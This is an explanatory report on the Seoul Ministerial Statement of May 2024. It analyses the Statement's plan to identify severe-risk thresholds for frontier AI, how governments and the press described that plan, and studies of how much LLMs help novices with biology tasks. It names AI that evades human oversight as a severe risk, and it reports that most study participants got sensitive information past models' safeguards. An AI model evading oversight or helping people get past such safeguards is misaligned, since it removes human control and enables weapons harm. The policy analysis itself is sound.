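# The commitment on severe-risk thresholds in the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024

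## The Seoul documents and the terms needed to read them

On 22 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), or "the Statement". The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations. Frontier AI means, roughly, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and mitigations are measures that make it less dangerous. The Statement itself sets no threshold. One day earlier, 16 AI companies had promised to set their own thresholds, at which a severe risk would become "intolerable". The two promises, which people often confuse, come from different parties and use different words for the risk, and only the companies said what they would do if a model crossed a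 threshold.

### The summit and who agreed to what

The Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom jointly hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was the second in a series that the British government had opened at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the main diplomatic product of the first summit was the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU called for international cooperation on AI safety. The Seoul summit was smaller. On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol of Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the UK chaired a video meeting of national leaders. On the second day, Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, and the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, led an in-person meeting of ministers. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the Bletchley theme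 of safety. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had made the first summit distinctive. The Statement reflects the wider agenda, with safety as one of its three parts.

The leaders' text is the Seoul Declaration of 21 May. Ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU joined it and annexed a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. The Australian government reprints both texts, along with the ministers' Statement, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Neither the Declaration nor its annex contains the word "threshold". On frontier AI developers, the leaders only recognised their "particular responsibility" and took note of what the companies had promised.

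That promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the company commitments), also dates from 21 May. Nine of the 16 companies are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The companies call their commitments voluntary in the text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a document that sets out how a company will assess and respond to severe risks. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai added their names in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), bringing the number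 of companies to 20.

The Statement followed on 22 May. By region, its signatories are:

- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Americas:** Canada, Chile, Mexico and the United States
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, the Philippines and Singapore
- **Europe:** France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, with the EU as a signatory in its own right
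- **The Middle East and Türkiye:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

That makes 27 countries plus the EU. Some sources give 28. A photo caption in Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), for example, has "28 countries and international organizations", which is right if the EU counts as one of the 28. A writer who gives "28 countries" may be confusing Seoul with Bletchley, where there were 28 countries plus the EU.

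The Independent reported that China did not sign the Statement, although the UK government reported in its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that China had attended in person and engaged in that day's discussions on AI safety. According to CSIS, the organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it had no part in the leaders' session. The UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes 20 governments, and China's is the only one of them that did not join the Statement. Eight signatories, including the Netherlands and New Zealand, do not appear on that list, so either it is incomplete or some governments joined without attending. A Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, has undertaken to set thresholds, but the Chinese government has no share in the ministers' plan to identify them.

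### The Statement's standing and structure

The Statement is a political text and is not legally binding. It has no clause on ratification, entry into force, monitoring or enforcement, and the ministers use the usual verbs of a summit communiqué, "recognize", "acknowledge", "affirm" and "plan". They use "plan" for thresholds, and write "we are committed" only in the parts on innovation and inclusivity, on subjects such as AI education and small firms' access to AI resources. The ministers also mention some treaties that bind the states that have joined them, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Statement adds nothing to those existing obligations. A government that did nothing about thresholds after May 2024 therefore broke no legal duty under the Statement, and any consequences it faced were political.

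The text is short, with 19 numbered paragraphs. The part on safety follows a two-paragraph preamble. It opens with general principles such as transparency and human oversight (1.1), then covers the role of governments in managing the risks of frontier AI, including identifying thresholds (1.2). The next two paragraphs give examples of severe risk, one about chemical and biological weapons (1.3) and one about AI that evades human oversight (1.4). The ministers then affirm the responsibility of developers (1.5) and the role of AI safety institutes (1.6), the public bodies that several governments had begun to set up to study and test advanced models.

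The innovation part (2.1 to 2.4) covers industrial growth, AI in public services, access to resources for small firms and researchers, and AI's energy use. The inclusivity part (3.1 to 3.3) covers sharing the benefits of AI, education, and the participation of developing countries.

The document closes with four paragraphs headed "Way Forward" (W1 to W4), in which the ministers commend the hosts, look forward to the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety, and restate their general aims. In W3 they also give their plan for thresholds and its timing. The word "thresholds" appears in only two of the document's 19 paragraphs, 1.2 and W3.

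### Frontier AI, severe risk and mitigation

The ministers did not define frontier AI, but the companies defined it as general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is the trained program itself, and a system is the model together with the tools and interfaces around it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that an earlier, otherwise identical definition referred to "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the frontier moves as models improve. Their examples in mid-2024 were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so a commitment about frontier AI now concerns a quite different set of models from those that existed when it was signed.

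Koessler and colleagues, following technical standards, define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The ministers used "severe" for the risks that concern them, and illustrated it with the two examples in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4, without a definition or number. The companies used "intolerable" for a severe risk that they will not accept unless adequate mitigations are in place. In the UK government's release at the close of the summit, Donelan also distinguished the two, referring to thresholds beyond which "they won't release their models" for companies and "thresholds where risks become severe" for countries.

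A mitigation is any measure that lowers a risk. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict who may use it, or guard its weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model and that a thief could use to run a copy. Unmitigated risk is the risk a model would pose without such measures, and residual risk is the risk that remains once they are in place. For example, if a model could help a novice make a chemical weapon and its developer then trains it to refuse, the unmitigated risk stays the same but the residual risk is smaller. The remaining risk comes from requests that still get past the refusals and from whatever a thief could do with stolen weights.

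The ministers' phrase "without appropriate mitigations" points to unmitigated risk, whereas the companies promised that if a system crossed a threshold, they would proceed only if they judged that residual risks would stay below it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies' safety frameworks commonly require a test of capabilities before mitigation, and afterwards either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use.

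### What a threshold is

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, at which someone should start to act differently. For example, the US National Weather Service uses flood stages for rivers. A flood stage is the gauge height at a given place above which rising water begins to endanger lives, property or commerce. Forecasters measure the height of the water, but they use judgement to set the flood stage for each place. When the river crosses it, they issue a flood warning.

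Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The National Weather Service also has an "action stage", another line on the same gauge, at which the Service or its partners take some step to prepare for possible flooding. That step differs from one gauge to the next. So two people can agree about the height of the river and still disagree about where a line should go or what anyone should do when the water reaches it.

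They can also disagree about whether height is the right thing to measure. People care about flood damage, and height is easy to read and usually goes along with it. But after a town builds a flood wall, the gauge gives the same reading while the houses behind the wall stay dry. Koessler and colleagues regard an AI model's capabilities as a similarly imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on such things as how many malicious people want to use the model and how well society has prepared. But capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk itself. The amount of computation used to train a model is even easier to measure, but it is a worse proxy. The EU's AI Act still uses it, classing general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) as posing systemic risk. Neither the ministers nor the companies mention computation among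 the things to consider.

Four terms recur in the debate about the Statement:

- A **capability threshold** is a threshold stated as something a model can do, such as give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, though some authors count the mitigations that must accompany it as part of the threshold.
- A **risk threshold** is a threshold stated as a probability and severity of harm, as in the American aviation rule, which Koessler and colleagues cite, that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should be no likelier than one in a billion per flight-hour.
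- A **halting condition** is a threshold whose crossing means that the developer does not develop the model further or does not release it.
- A **red line**, in the strict sense, is a limit that nobody may cross whatever the mitigations.

Writers do not keep to these meanings. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for what they would call capability thresholds, since OpenAI defined them by what its models could do. "Red line" is the loosest of the four terms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) derives the idea from the prohibitions on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the claim that some risks call for a ban rather than careful management. It then describes the Statement and the company commitments as the beginning of such efforts in AI. This overstates what the Seoul texts do, because both allow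 for mitigation at the point where a ban would leave no room for it.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also spoke of "red lines" when she welcomed the company commitments in the UK government's release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. She meant the points at which development would be unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation", which is much weaker than a prohibition. The trade magazine Computer Weekly used "red lines" in its headline about the ministers' agreement, but the Statement contains neither "red line" nor "intolerable".

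## What the ministers agreed to do about thresholds

The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit planned to prepare proposals on thresholds. They did not promise to adopt any, and they left open whether every signatory would use the same ones. The plan is in W3, and paragraphs 1.2 and 1.3 help to explain it.

### The two tasks in paragraph W3

The first sentence of W3 reads like a compromise. In it, the ministers acknowledge that they need more data on "certain risks" and recognise a need for "empirically grounded, proactive measures" on dangerous capabilities. A government could cite the sentence to support either waiting for better evidence or acting early.

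The plan comes next. The ministers say that they will work with the private sector, civil society and academia on two tasks:

- to identify thresholds at which the level of risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations"
- to define the capabilities of frontier AI "that could pose severe risks"

The word "and" joins the two parts of the plan. *Guide to climate negotiations terminology* (Duvic-Paoli, Madariaga and colleagues, 2024), a handbook for diplomats, explains that "and" in climate texts means states must satisfy all the connected clauses. If the same holds here, a list of dangerous capabilities would complete only half of the plan.

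To identify a threshold, governments would have to decide how much risk is severe, such as a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand people. To define a capability, they would have to describe something a model can do, such as talk an untrained person through making a nerve agent. They would need the list of capabilities to know what to test models for, and the level of risk to explain why they had drawn the line where they did.

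In paragraph 1.3, the ministers wrote that assessing risk "may involve defining and measuring" a model's dangerous capabilities, considered "in context and without appropriate mitigations". This was one possible way to find out how large the risk is, but in W3 the ministers plan to do it. The words "in context" are there because a capability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A model connected to laboratory equipment could do things that the same model in a chat window could not.

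In 1.2 the ministers list other things that an assessment may take into account, including a model's limitations and propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), its foreseeable uses and misuses, the wider system it forms part of, and its reach. They also list "implemented safeguards", which fits awkwardly with a threshold that concerns the risk *without* appropriate mitigations. The two are consistent if the threshold marks the point at which safeguards become necessary and the fuller assessment shows whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. This reading is sensible, but the ministers did not state it.

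The ministers gave the thresholds a wide scope. In 1.2, they discuss frameworks for managing risk only for models that are "commercially or publicly available". The sentence on thresholds has no such limit and covers "design, development, deployment and use". A model that a company has built and uses only internally could therefore be over a threshold.

### What the verbs signal

The ministers used different verbs for different subjects, and thresholds did not get the firmest ones.

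| Subject | The ministers' verb | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources for small firms and researchers | "we are committed" | 2.3 |
| AI education | "we are committed" | 3.2 |
| Advances in AI technologies | "We are committed" | 3.3 |
| Future scientific reports on AI risk | "We resolve" | W2 |
| Sharing best practices and safety-testing guidelines | "we plan" | 1.6 |
| Identifying thresholds and defining capabilities | "We plan" | W3 |
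| Governments' role in identifying thresholds | "We further acknowledge" | 1.2 |

Mild verbs are normal in a text of this kind. International lawyers generally agree that an agreement between states is legally binding only if the states intend it to be. *Twilight existence of nonbinding international agreements* gives the example of a conference where the United States and other Western delegations put on record that the Final Act was not a "legal" commitment. Drafters can also show through their choice of words that states do not intend to be bound. In *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" and to consider "should", "intend to" or "expect to". Jeremy Hill, a treaty lawyer and consultant to the British foreign ministry, gave similar advice to a Council of Europe workshop. His *'Good' or 'bad' practices on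 the types of provisions* (2024) recommends writing provisions "as expressions of intent rather than as obligations". The ministers used "plan" and "ambition", which fit this advice well, and never wrote that they "shall", "will" or "agree to" do anything.

Even "committed" would not have bound the ministers in law. Hill lists treaty terms beside their non-binding counterparts, and the counterpart of "obligations" is "commitments". The choice between "we plan" and "we are committed" was therefore political and concerned how firmly the ministers wanted to stand behind each promise. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since ministries already run education programmes and can expand them on their own authority, whereas thresholds depend on unfinished science and on partners outside government. Still, the ministers could have committed to the effort without guaranteeing the result,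 as they did when they resolved to work together on future scientific reports.

The ministers or their officials probably chose the word "plan" on purpose, since negotiators do weigh single verbs. Bodansky (2016) describes an "obsession" with the legal character of the Paris climate agreement, in which the choice between "shall" and "should" mattered to states even though the agreement has no enforcement mechanism.

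The verb in 1.2, "acknowledge", is weaker still. According to Duvic-Paoli and colleagues, to "acknowledge" or "recognize" something in a climate text is to admit that it is true or that it exists. The strongest verb a climate conference can use is "decides". If "acknowledge" has the same meaning in 1.2, the ministers admitted that governments have a role in identifying thresholds but did not promise to take it on.

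Researchers at the University of Toronto have rules for such distinctions, because they check each year whether the G7 and G20 governments have kept their summit promises. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) requires a commitment to be discrete, precise enough to measure, politically binding and directed at the future, and to bind the members themselves to act. The researchers do not count phrases such as "recognize the importance" or "look forward to", but they appear to count "intend to", the listed phrase closest to "plan to". Under these rules, 1.2 would fail. W3 would probably pass, and might count as two commitments because "and" usually divides a sentence into separate commitments. W3 could fail only the precision test. Anyone can check whether proposals exist, but nobody can measure whether a threshold is at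 the point where risk becomes "severe", because the ministers have not defined the word.

A promise can pass all five tests and still be weak. The Global Governance Program also sorts commitments into high and low binding, mainly by whether governments promise to do more than before. W3 does well on that criterion because no earlier summit had taken on the task. But the researchers also consider how strong the promised action is. Their low group includes commitments to consider something, prepare for it or develop a roadmap, so "developing proposals for consideration" belongs there too.

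There is some evidence that governments comply more with commitments that use stronger verbs. The manual reports an analysis of more than 200 G20 commitments, by John Kirton and Jessica Rapson, in which the binding strength of the verb predicted compliance better than any other factor they tested. At the G7's 1996 summit in Lyon, compliance averaged 78% for 12 commitments in the high group and 60% for nine in the low group. For the 2025 summit the manual gives 78% and 35%, but the researchers had first halved the scores of the weaker commitments to penalise their lack of ambition. Without that adjustment the lower figure is about 70%. Individual cases also vary. One G20 climate promise from 2010 that began "We are committed to support" scored 13%, while one from 2012 that only reiterated an earlier commitment scored 85%. All these figures come from much smaller and longer-established groups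 of governments than the one that met in Seoul. They give a modest reason to expect less from "plan" than from "are committed".

### The deadline

The ministers set a loose deadline for W3. Their stated ambition was "developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the next summit, the AI Action Summit, which France was to host. The British government expected that summit in early 2025, so the signatories had well under a year.

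A government can miss an "ambition" without breaking its word. The ministers also hoped to have only proposals by the summit, and these were "for consideration", so nobody was committed to accepting them. The ministers did not say who would consider them. It is also unclear whether "in advance of" goes with "developing" or with "consideration". On the first reading, officials had to finish the proposals before the summit, and on the second, somebody also had to discuss them by then. Neither reading requires governments to have a threshold in force when the summit opened.

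### What the text leaves out

The Statement gives no number for severe risk, whether a probability, a death toll or a sum of money. This is its least surprising omission, because the ministers were commissioning proposals and could hardly specify the answer in advance. A method for arriving at a number would have mattered more, but the Statement doesn't give one either.

The Statement contains no working group, timetable of meetings or method for settling disagreements, whether between two governments or between a government and a company. Nor did the ministers put anyone in charge. The AI safety institutes were the obvious candidates. In 1.6 the ministers asked them and similar bodies to share best practices and evaluation datasets and to help establish guidelines for safety testing, but not to work on thresholds. W3 assigns that work to "we", meaning all the signatories together. The list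 of partners also differs between paragraphs, since 1.2 includes "the international community" and W3 does not.

No signatory has a duty to adopt a proposal, however good, and the ministers attached no consequence to crossing a threshold. They came closest in 1.2, where they recognised their growing role in promoting credible external evaluations of models that "could pose severe risks". They did not require these evaluations or connect that sentence to thresholds, though one might infer from it that a model over a threshold should at least be tested by someone other than its developer. One could also infer from the phrase "without appropriate mitigations" that a developer whose model crosses a threshold ought to put mitigations in place, but the ministers did not say so.

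The ministers did not use the companies' word "intolerable". They also did not use "halt" or any equivalent, so the Statement contains no instruction for developers to stop work on a model or withhold it.

### Whether the thresholds have to be the same everywhere

In 1.2 the ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks for managing risk "in our respective jurisdictions", which points to separate national arrangements. The phrase applies to the frameworks and not to the thresholds, which come two sentences later. But a threshold has to operate within a framework, so if each country has its own framework, each could have its own threshold. In the preamble the ministers also acknowledged their "different domestic capacities". Kenya and the United States, for example, do not have the same means of testing a frontier model. Many accounts of the Statement describe the thresholds as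 shared or international, but the ministers did not write this.

However, it is reasonable to infer that many of the signatories hoped for a common answer. In W3 the ministers use "we" collectively, and in the same paragraph they speak of "our collective understanding". In the opening paragraph they affirm the need for "collaborative international approaches". They also hoped to have proposals ready before a single summit, which would be odd if these were 28 unconnected national exercises.

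The ministers did not, however, commit to a shared threshold. The Statement uses "shared" several times, with nouns such as "intent", "vision" and "understanding", but never with "thresholds". In 1.6 the ministers aim for "interoperability" in AI safety activity, meaning that one country's methods should work with another's, but they do not ask the same of thresholds. France and Japan could each have published a different threshold after consulting companies and academics without contradicting the Statement.

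### How officials and journalists presented it

In its press release, the UK government, as co-host, presented the Statement as the first agreement between countries to develop "shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI development and deployment. "Develop" is an acceptable paraphrase of "identify" and "define", and the ministers did mean to cover both development and deployment. The government added "shared", a plausible reading that it presented as part of the agreement. Lower down in the press release, it stated more modestly that countries had "set the ambition of developing proposals", which follows W3 almost word for word.

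The release also used stronger wording than the statement. In 1.4 the ministers "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse and misalignment, including by working with developers on safeguards. According to the release, countries had "committed to working with companies" on those safeguards. On its web page for the AI Seoul Summit statement, the government wrote that countries "agree concrete steps to advance AI safety", but the only step on thresholds was to prepare proposals.

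On 23 May the wording became stronger again. A UK government minister, Saqib Bhatti, told the House of Commons that countries had "agreed to set thresholds" for when capabilities could pose severe risks. The ministers had agreed only to identify thresholds, which means finding or proposing them, not deciding on them. Bhatti did add that countries would develop proposals for discussion ahead of the French summit. In the questions that followed, which appear in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit Debate* (2024), he said of the companies' promise that "those thresholds will be divined at the AI action summit in France". "Divined" may be a slip for "defined". Either way the remark is misleading, because the companies had undertaken to publish their own thresholds before the summit, not to have governments define them there.

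Landi (2024) reported in the Independent article *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* that the countries would develop "an internationally recognised threshold for AI model capabilities". This is further from the ministers' text than the British press release is. The ministers wrote of thresholds in the plural, distinguished the level of risk from the capabilities, and did not mention international recognition. Landi also wrote that the signatories had set a "target" of developing proposals, which fairly renders "ambition". But the article said governments would discuss the proposals at the French summit, where the ministers had written "in advance of" it.

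Computer Weekly used "red lines" in its headline and "unacceptable" in the sentence beneath. Both are wrong, and these errors matter more than the word "shared". A strict red line holds whatever the mitigations, whereas the ministers meant a point at which mitigations become necessary. "Unacceptable" is close to the companies' "intolerable", so it attributes to governments a judgement that only the companies had promised to make. The article itself is better. It reports that the thresholds concern risks that would be "severe without appropriate mitigations" and that the Statement "lacked specificity". But it also describes countries as "collectively agreeing on risk thresholds", which they had not undertaken to do.

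Some accounts kept closer to the text. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes an agreement "to work together to identify thresholds", keeps the word "ambition", and covers the companies' "intolerable" risks under a separate heading. However, it too calls the thresholds "shared". The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that the countries "agreed to work together against threats from cutting-edge AI", which is accurate but general enough to describe almost any summit on AI safety.

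### How much the pledge was worth

A defender of the pledge could say that the ministers went further than they had to. The national leaders had left thresholds out of their declaration the day before, yet the ministers named a task, the partners they would work with and a date. On the Global Governance Program's proposed scale of ambition, a commitment with both a target and a timetable ranks among the most ambitious. The date was not firm, but it was close enough that the same politicians might still be in office, and outsiders could ask in early 2025 where the proposals were. The ministers also claimed a role for governments on thresholds, which the companies had just undertaken to handle in their own safety frameworks.

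The Statement could still have effects without legal force. The State Department's guidance notes that a non-binding text "may carry significant moral or political weight". The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that develops and codifies international law, has been working on a definition of such agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, reports that its drafting committee provisionally defined them as agreements that do not "as such" create rights or obligations. The committee added "as such" partly because these agreements might still have "other important consequences", for example in the interpretation of a treaty. The Statement's effects were more likely to be political. A member of parliament could quote W3 when questioning a minister, and an official who wanted money to study thresholds could cite it in a budget request.

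The signatories could have done everything they planned without any government adopting a threshold. For example, officials from a few countries could have written a short paper of proposals in January 2025, and ministers could have read it and rejected every one. If nobody had written anything, it would have been hard to blame any one government, because the task belonged to all of them. Duvic-Paoli and colleagues make a related point about treaties, in which a duty on "each party" falls on every state individually, while a duty on "all parties" may be only collective. And since the ministers had not defined "severe", they could have presented almost any list of worrying capabilities as the thresholds.

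On the wording alone, the sceptic has the better argument. Outsiders can check only whether there were proposals before the French summit, and the ministers described even that as an ambition. They postponed every decision that would turn a proposal into a threshold that someone has to act on.

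## The two examples of severe risk: weapons assistance and evading human oversight

The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit did not define severe risk, but in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 they gave two examples of what could cause it. One is a model that helps people obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and the other is a model that evades human oversight. Both are examples of severe risk only. The companies had to give examples of intolerable risk, and in the text that AGORA reproduces, they promised "specific examples of situations" in which their models would pose it.

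### Help with chemical or biological weapons

According to 1.3, severe risks could come from a model that can "meaningfully assist non-state actors in advancing" work on chemical or biological weapons. This includes developing, producing, acquiring or using the weapons, and the ministers added their "means of delivery". Nearly every phrase in the ministers' sentence affects which models it covers.

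"Meaningfully" rules out trivial help. A library or a search engine already helps anyone who wants to learn about toxins, so the relevant measure is how much a model adds. Researchers call this uplift, the improvement in a person's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. The ministers did not use the term "uplift" or name a point of comparison, but "meaningfully" is hard to interpret without one.

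The words "in advancing" broaden the example to include help with a weapon that is never finished. If a model gets someone from the fourth step of a twenty-step process to the tenth, it has advanced the development of the weapon, even if the person then gives up.

The term "non-state actors" excludes governments. The ministers did not define it, but they cited the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That would include a lone student, a cult, a company or an army officer acting without orders. The UK government's closing press release paraphrased the ministers' wording less precisely, as "helping malicious actors to acquire or use" such weapons. "Malicious actors" could include hostile governments, and the paraphrase also omits "meaningfully". The release's notes quote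 the original correctly.

Development, production, acquisition and use together cover far more than laboratory work. A model that performs poorly at biology could still fall within this example if it were good at finding suppliers or planning an attack with an existing weapon. "Means of delivery" is probably narrower than it sounds. In Resolution 1540 it covers missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed for such use", which would exclude an ordinary civilian drone. Advice on misusing such a drone would presumably still count as help with "use".

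### Why the ministers cited two treaties and a resolution

After describing the weapons example, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, Resolution 1540 and human rights law.

States that join the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. They must also forbid people under their jurisdiction to do these things. An international organisation in The Hague inspects their chemical industries. The 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, bans developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, as well as equipment for delivering them in war.

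Both treaties mainly govern what states do. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 because it was worried about terrorists and traffickers. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allowed it to set binding rules, according to the policy institute Chatham House. States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit anyone from making, acquiring or using such weapons, or from assisting or financing an attempt. They must also control the relevant materials, for example by guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports.

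These rules give the weapons example a firm base. Governments had agreed long ago that a chemical attack by a terrorist group would be a grave matter, so the signatories did not have to argue about it. The ministers needed to add "in accordance with each state's obligations" because the signatories' obligations differ. When Israel joined the Statement, for instance, it had signed but not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and was not a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. Resolution 1540, however, binds every member of the UN.

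It is less clear how far the resolution applies to AI. Its ban on assistance was written with human accomplices in mind and probably does not cover a developer whose model helps a stranger without the developer's knowledge. The duty to control materials is more likely to apply, because the UN Security Council defined "related materials" to include technology on national control lists. A government could arguably bring a dangerous model under that duty by adding it to its list. But the resolution does not require governments to list such models or to set a threshold for AI.

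The companies also have reason to consult these texts, because they promised to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. An American developer would find it hard to defend a threshold that ignored chemical weapons.

### Can anyone measure "meaningfully assist"?

To find out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, with a list of goals but no instructions. Together, the tasks modelled making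 a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models gave no detectable help on this measure. But the researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if LLMs had doubled the odds of success.

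Hong and colleagues therefore added an analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have reduced people's chances by a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half, but a modest benefit was most likely. This evidence is weaker than a planned analysis would provide, because the researchers chose to pool the results after seeing how few people had finished.

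Whether this counts as meaningful assistance depends partly on the words "in advancing", which could cover progress short of completion. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and the estimated probability that LLMs helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. However, almost nobody finished, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what constitutes meaningful uplift for novices. The trial makes a very large effect from these models unlikely, at least for laboratory work. Whether a 1.4-fold improvement would be enough depends on where governments set the threshold.

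A small improvement could matter a lot if it applied at every stage. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working, which leaves less than a 1% chance of completing all seven. If a model made every step 1.42 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise from 0.8% to about 9%. If it helped with only one step, the chance would be about 1.1%. Olvera's view is closer to the one-step case, because she thinks AI helps substantially with sourcing but most of the other steps are physical and depend on skill. The trial also gives little sign that gains multiply. The estimated improvement for the three core tasks together was 1.32-fold, whereas separate 1.42-fold gains on each would multiply to about 2.9-fold.

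The trial only partly matches the ministers' wording. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial came close to testing capability "without appropriate mitigations". But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so they did not test "acquisition", the stage at which Olvera expects AI to help most. They also studied novices, whereas the ministers referred to non-state actors, some of whom have scientific training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university-level biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

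The models are also old. Most dated from the first half of 2025, and participants could use GPT-5 only from the seventh week. How much this matters depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice, a better chatbot might not help much. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND, a research institute, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which found that the LLMs often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, similarly described answers that "looked plausible but were wrong" in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Newer models may well avoid such errors, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

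### Computer tasks and developers' own tests

Computer-based tests have shown much larger uplift than the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours to solve difficult biology problems. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models were about as old as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the technology. A government that tested for uplift with written questions could therefore conclude that a model was over the threshold even if laboratory tests led another government to the opposite conclusion.

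The sample was small, at 57 people, some of whom had experience evaluating language models. Even so, the LLMs often did better alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that people with more practice would have got better results from them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Some developers have tried to decide in advance how much uplift is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary attacks, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with. To exceed the threshold, the improvement in scores had to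 be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range. It had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with a model's help and when they used the model to revise an earlier plan.

Neither the chemical nor the biological plans met the standard, although the specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. Good instructions did not necessarily lead to much better plans than a search engine did. Only the radiological plans met the standard, and they no longer did in a retest after the developers added mitigations. The earlier result is the relevant one for the ministers' purposes because it shows the risk before those mitigations. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the specialists' estimates of success were informed guesses.

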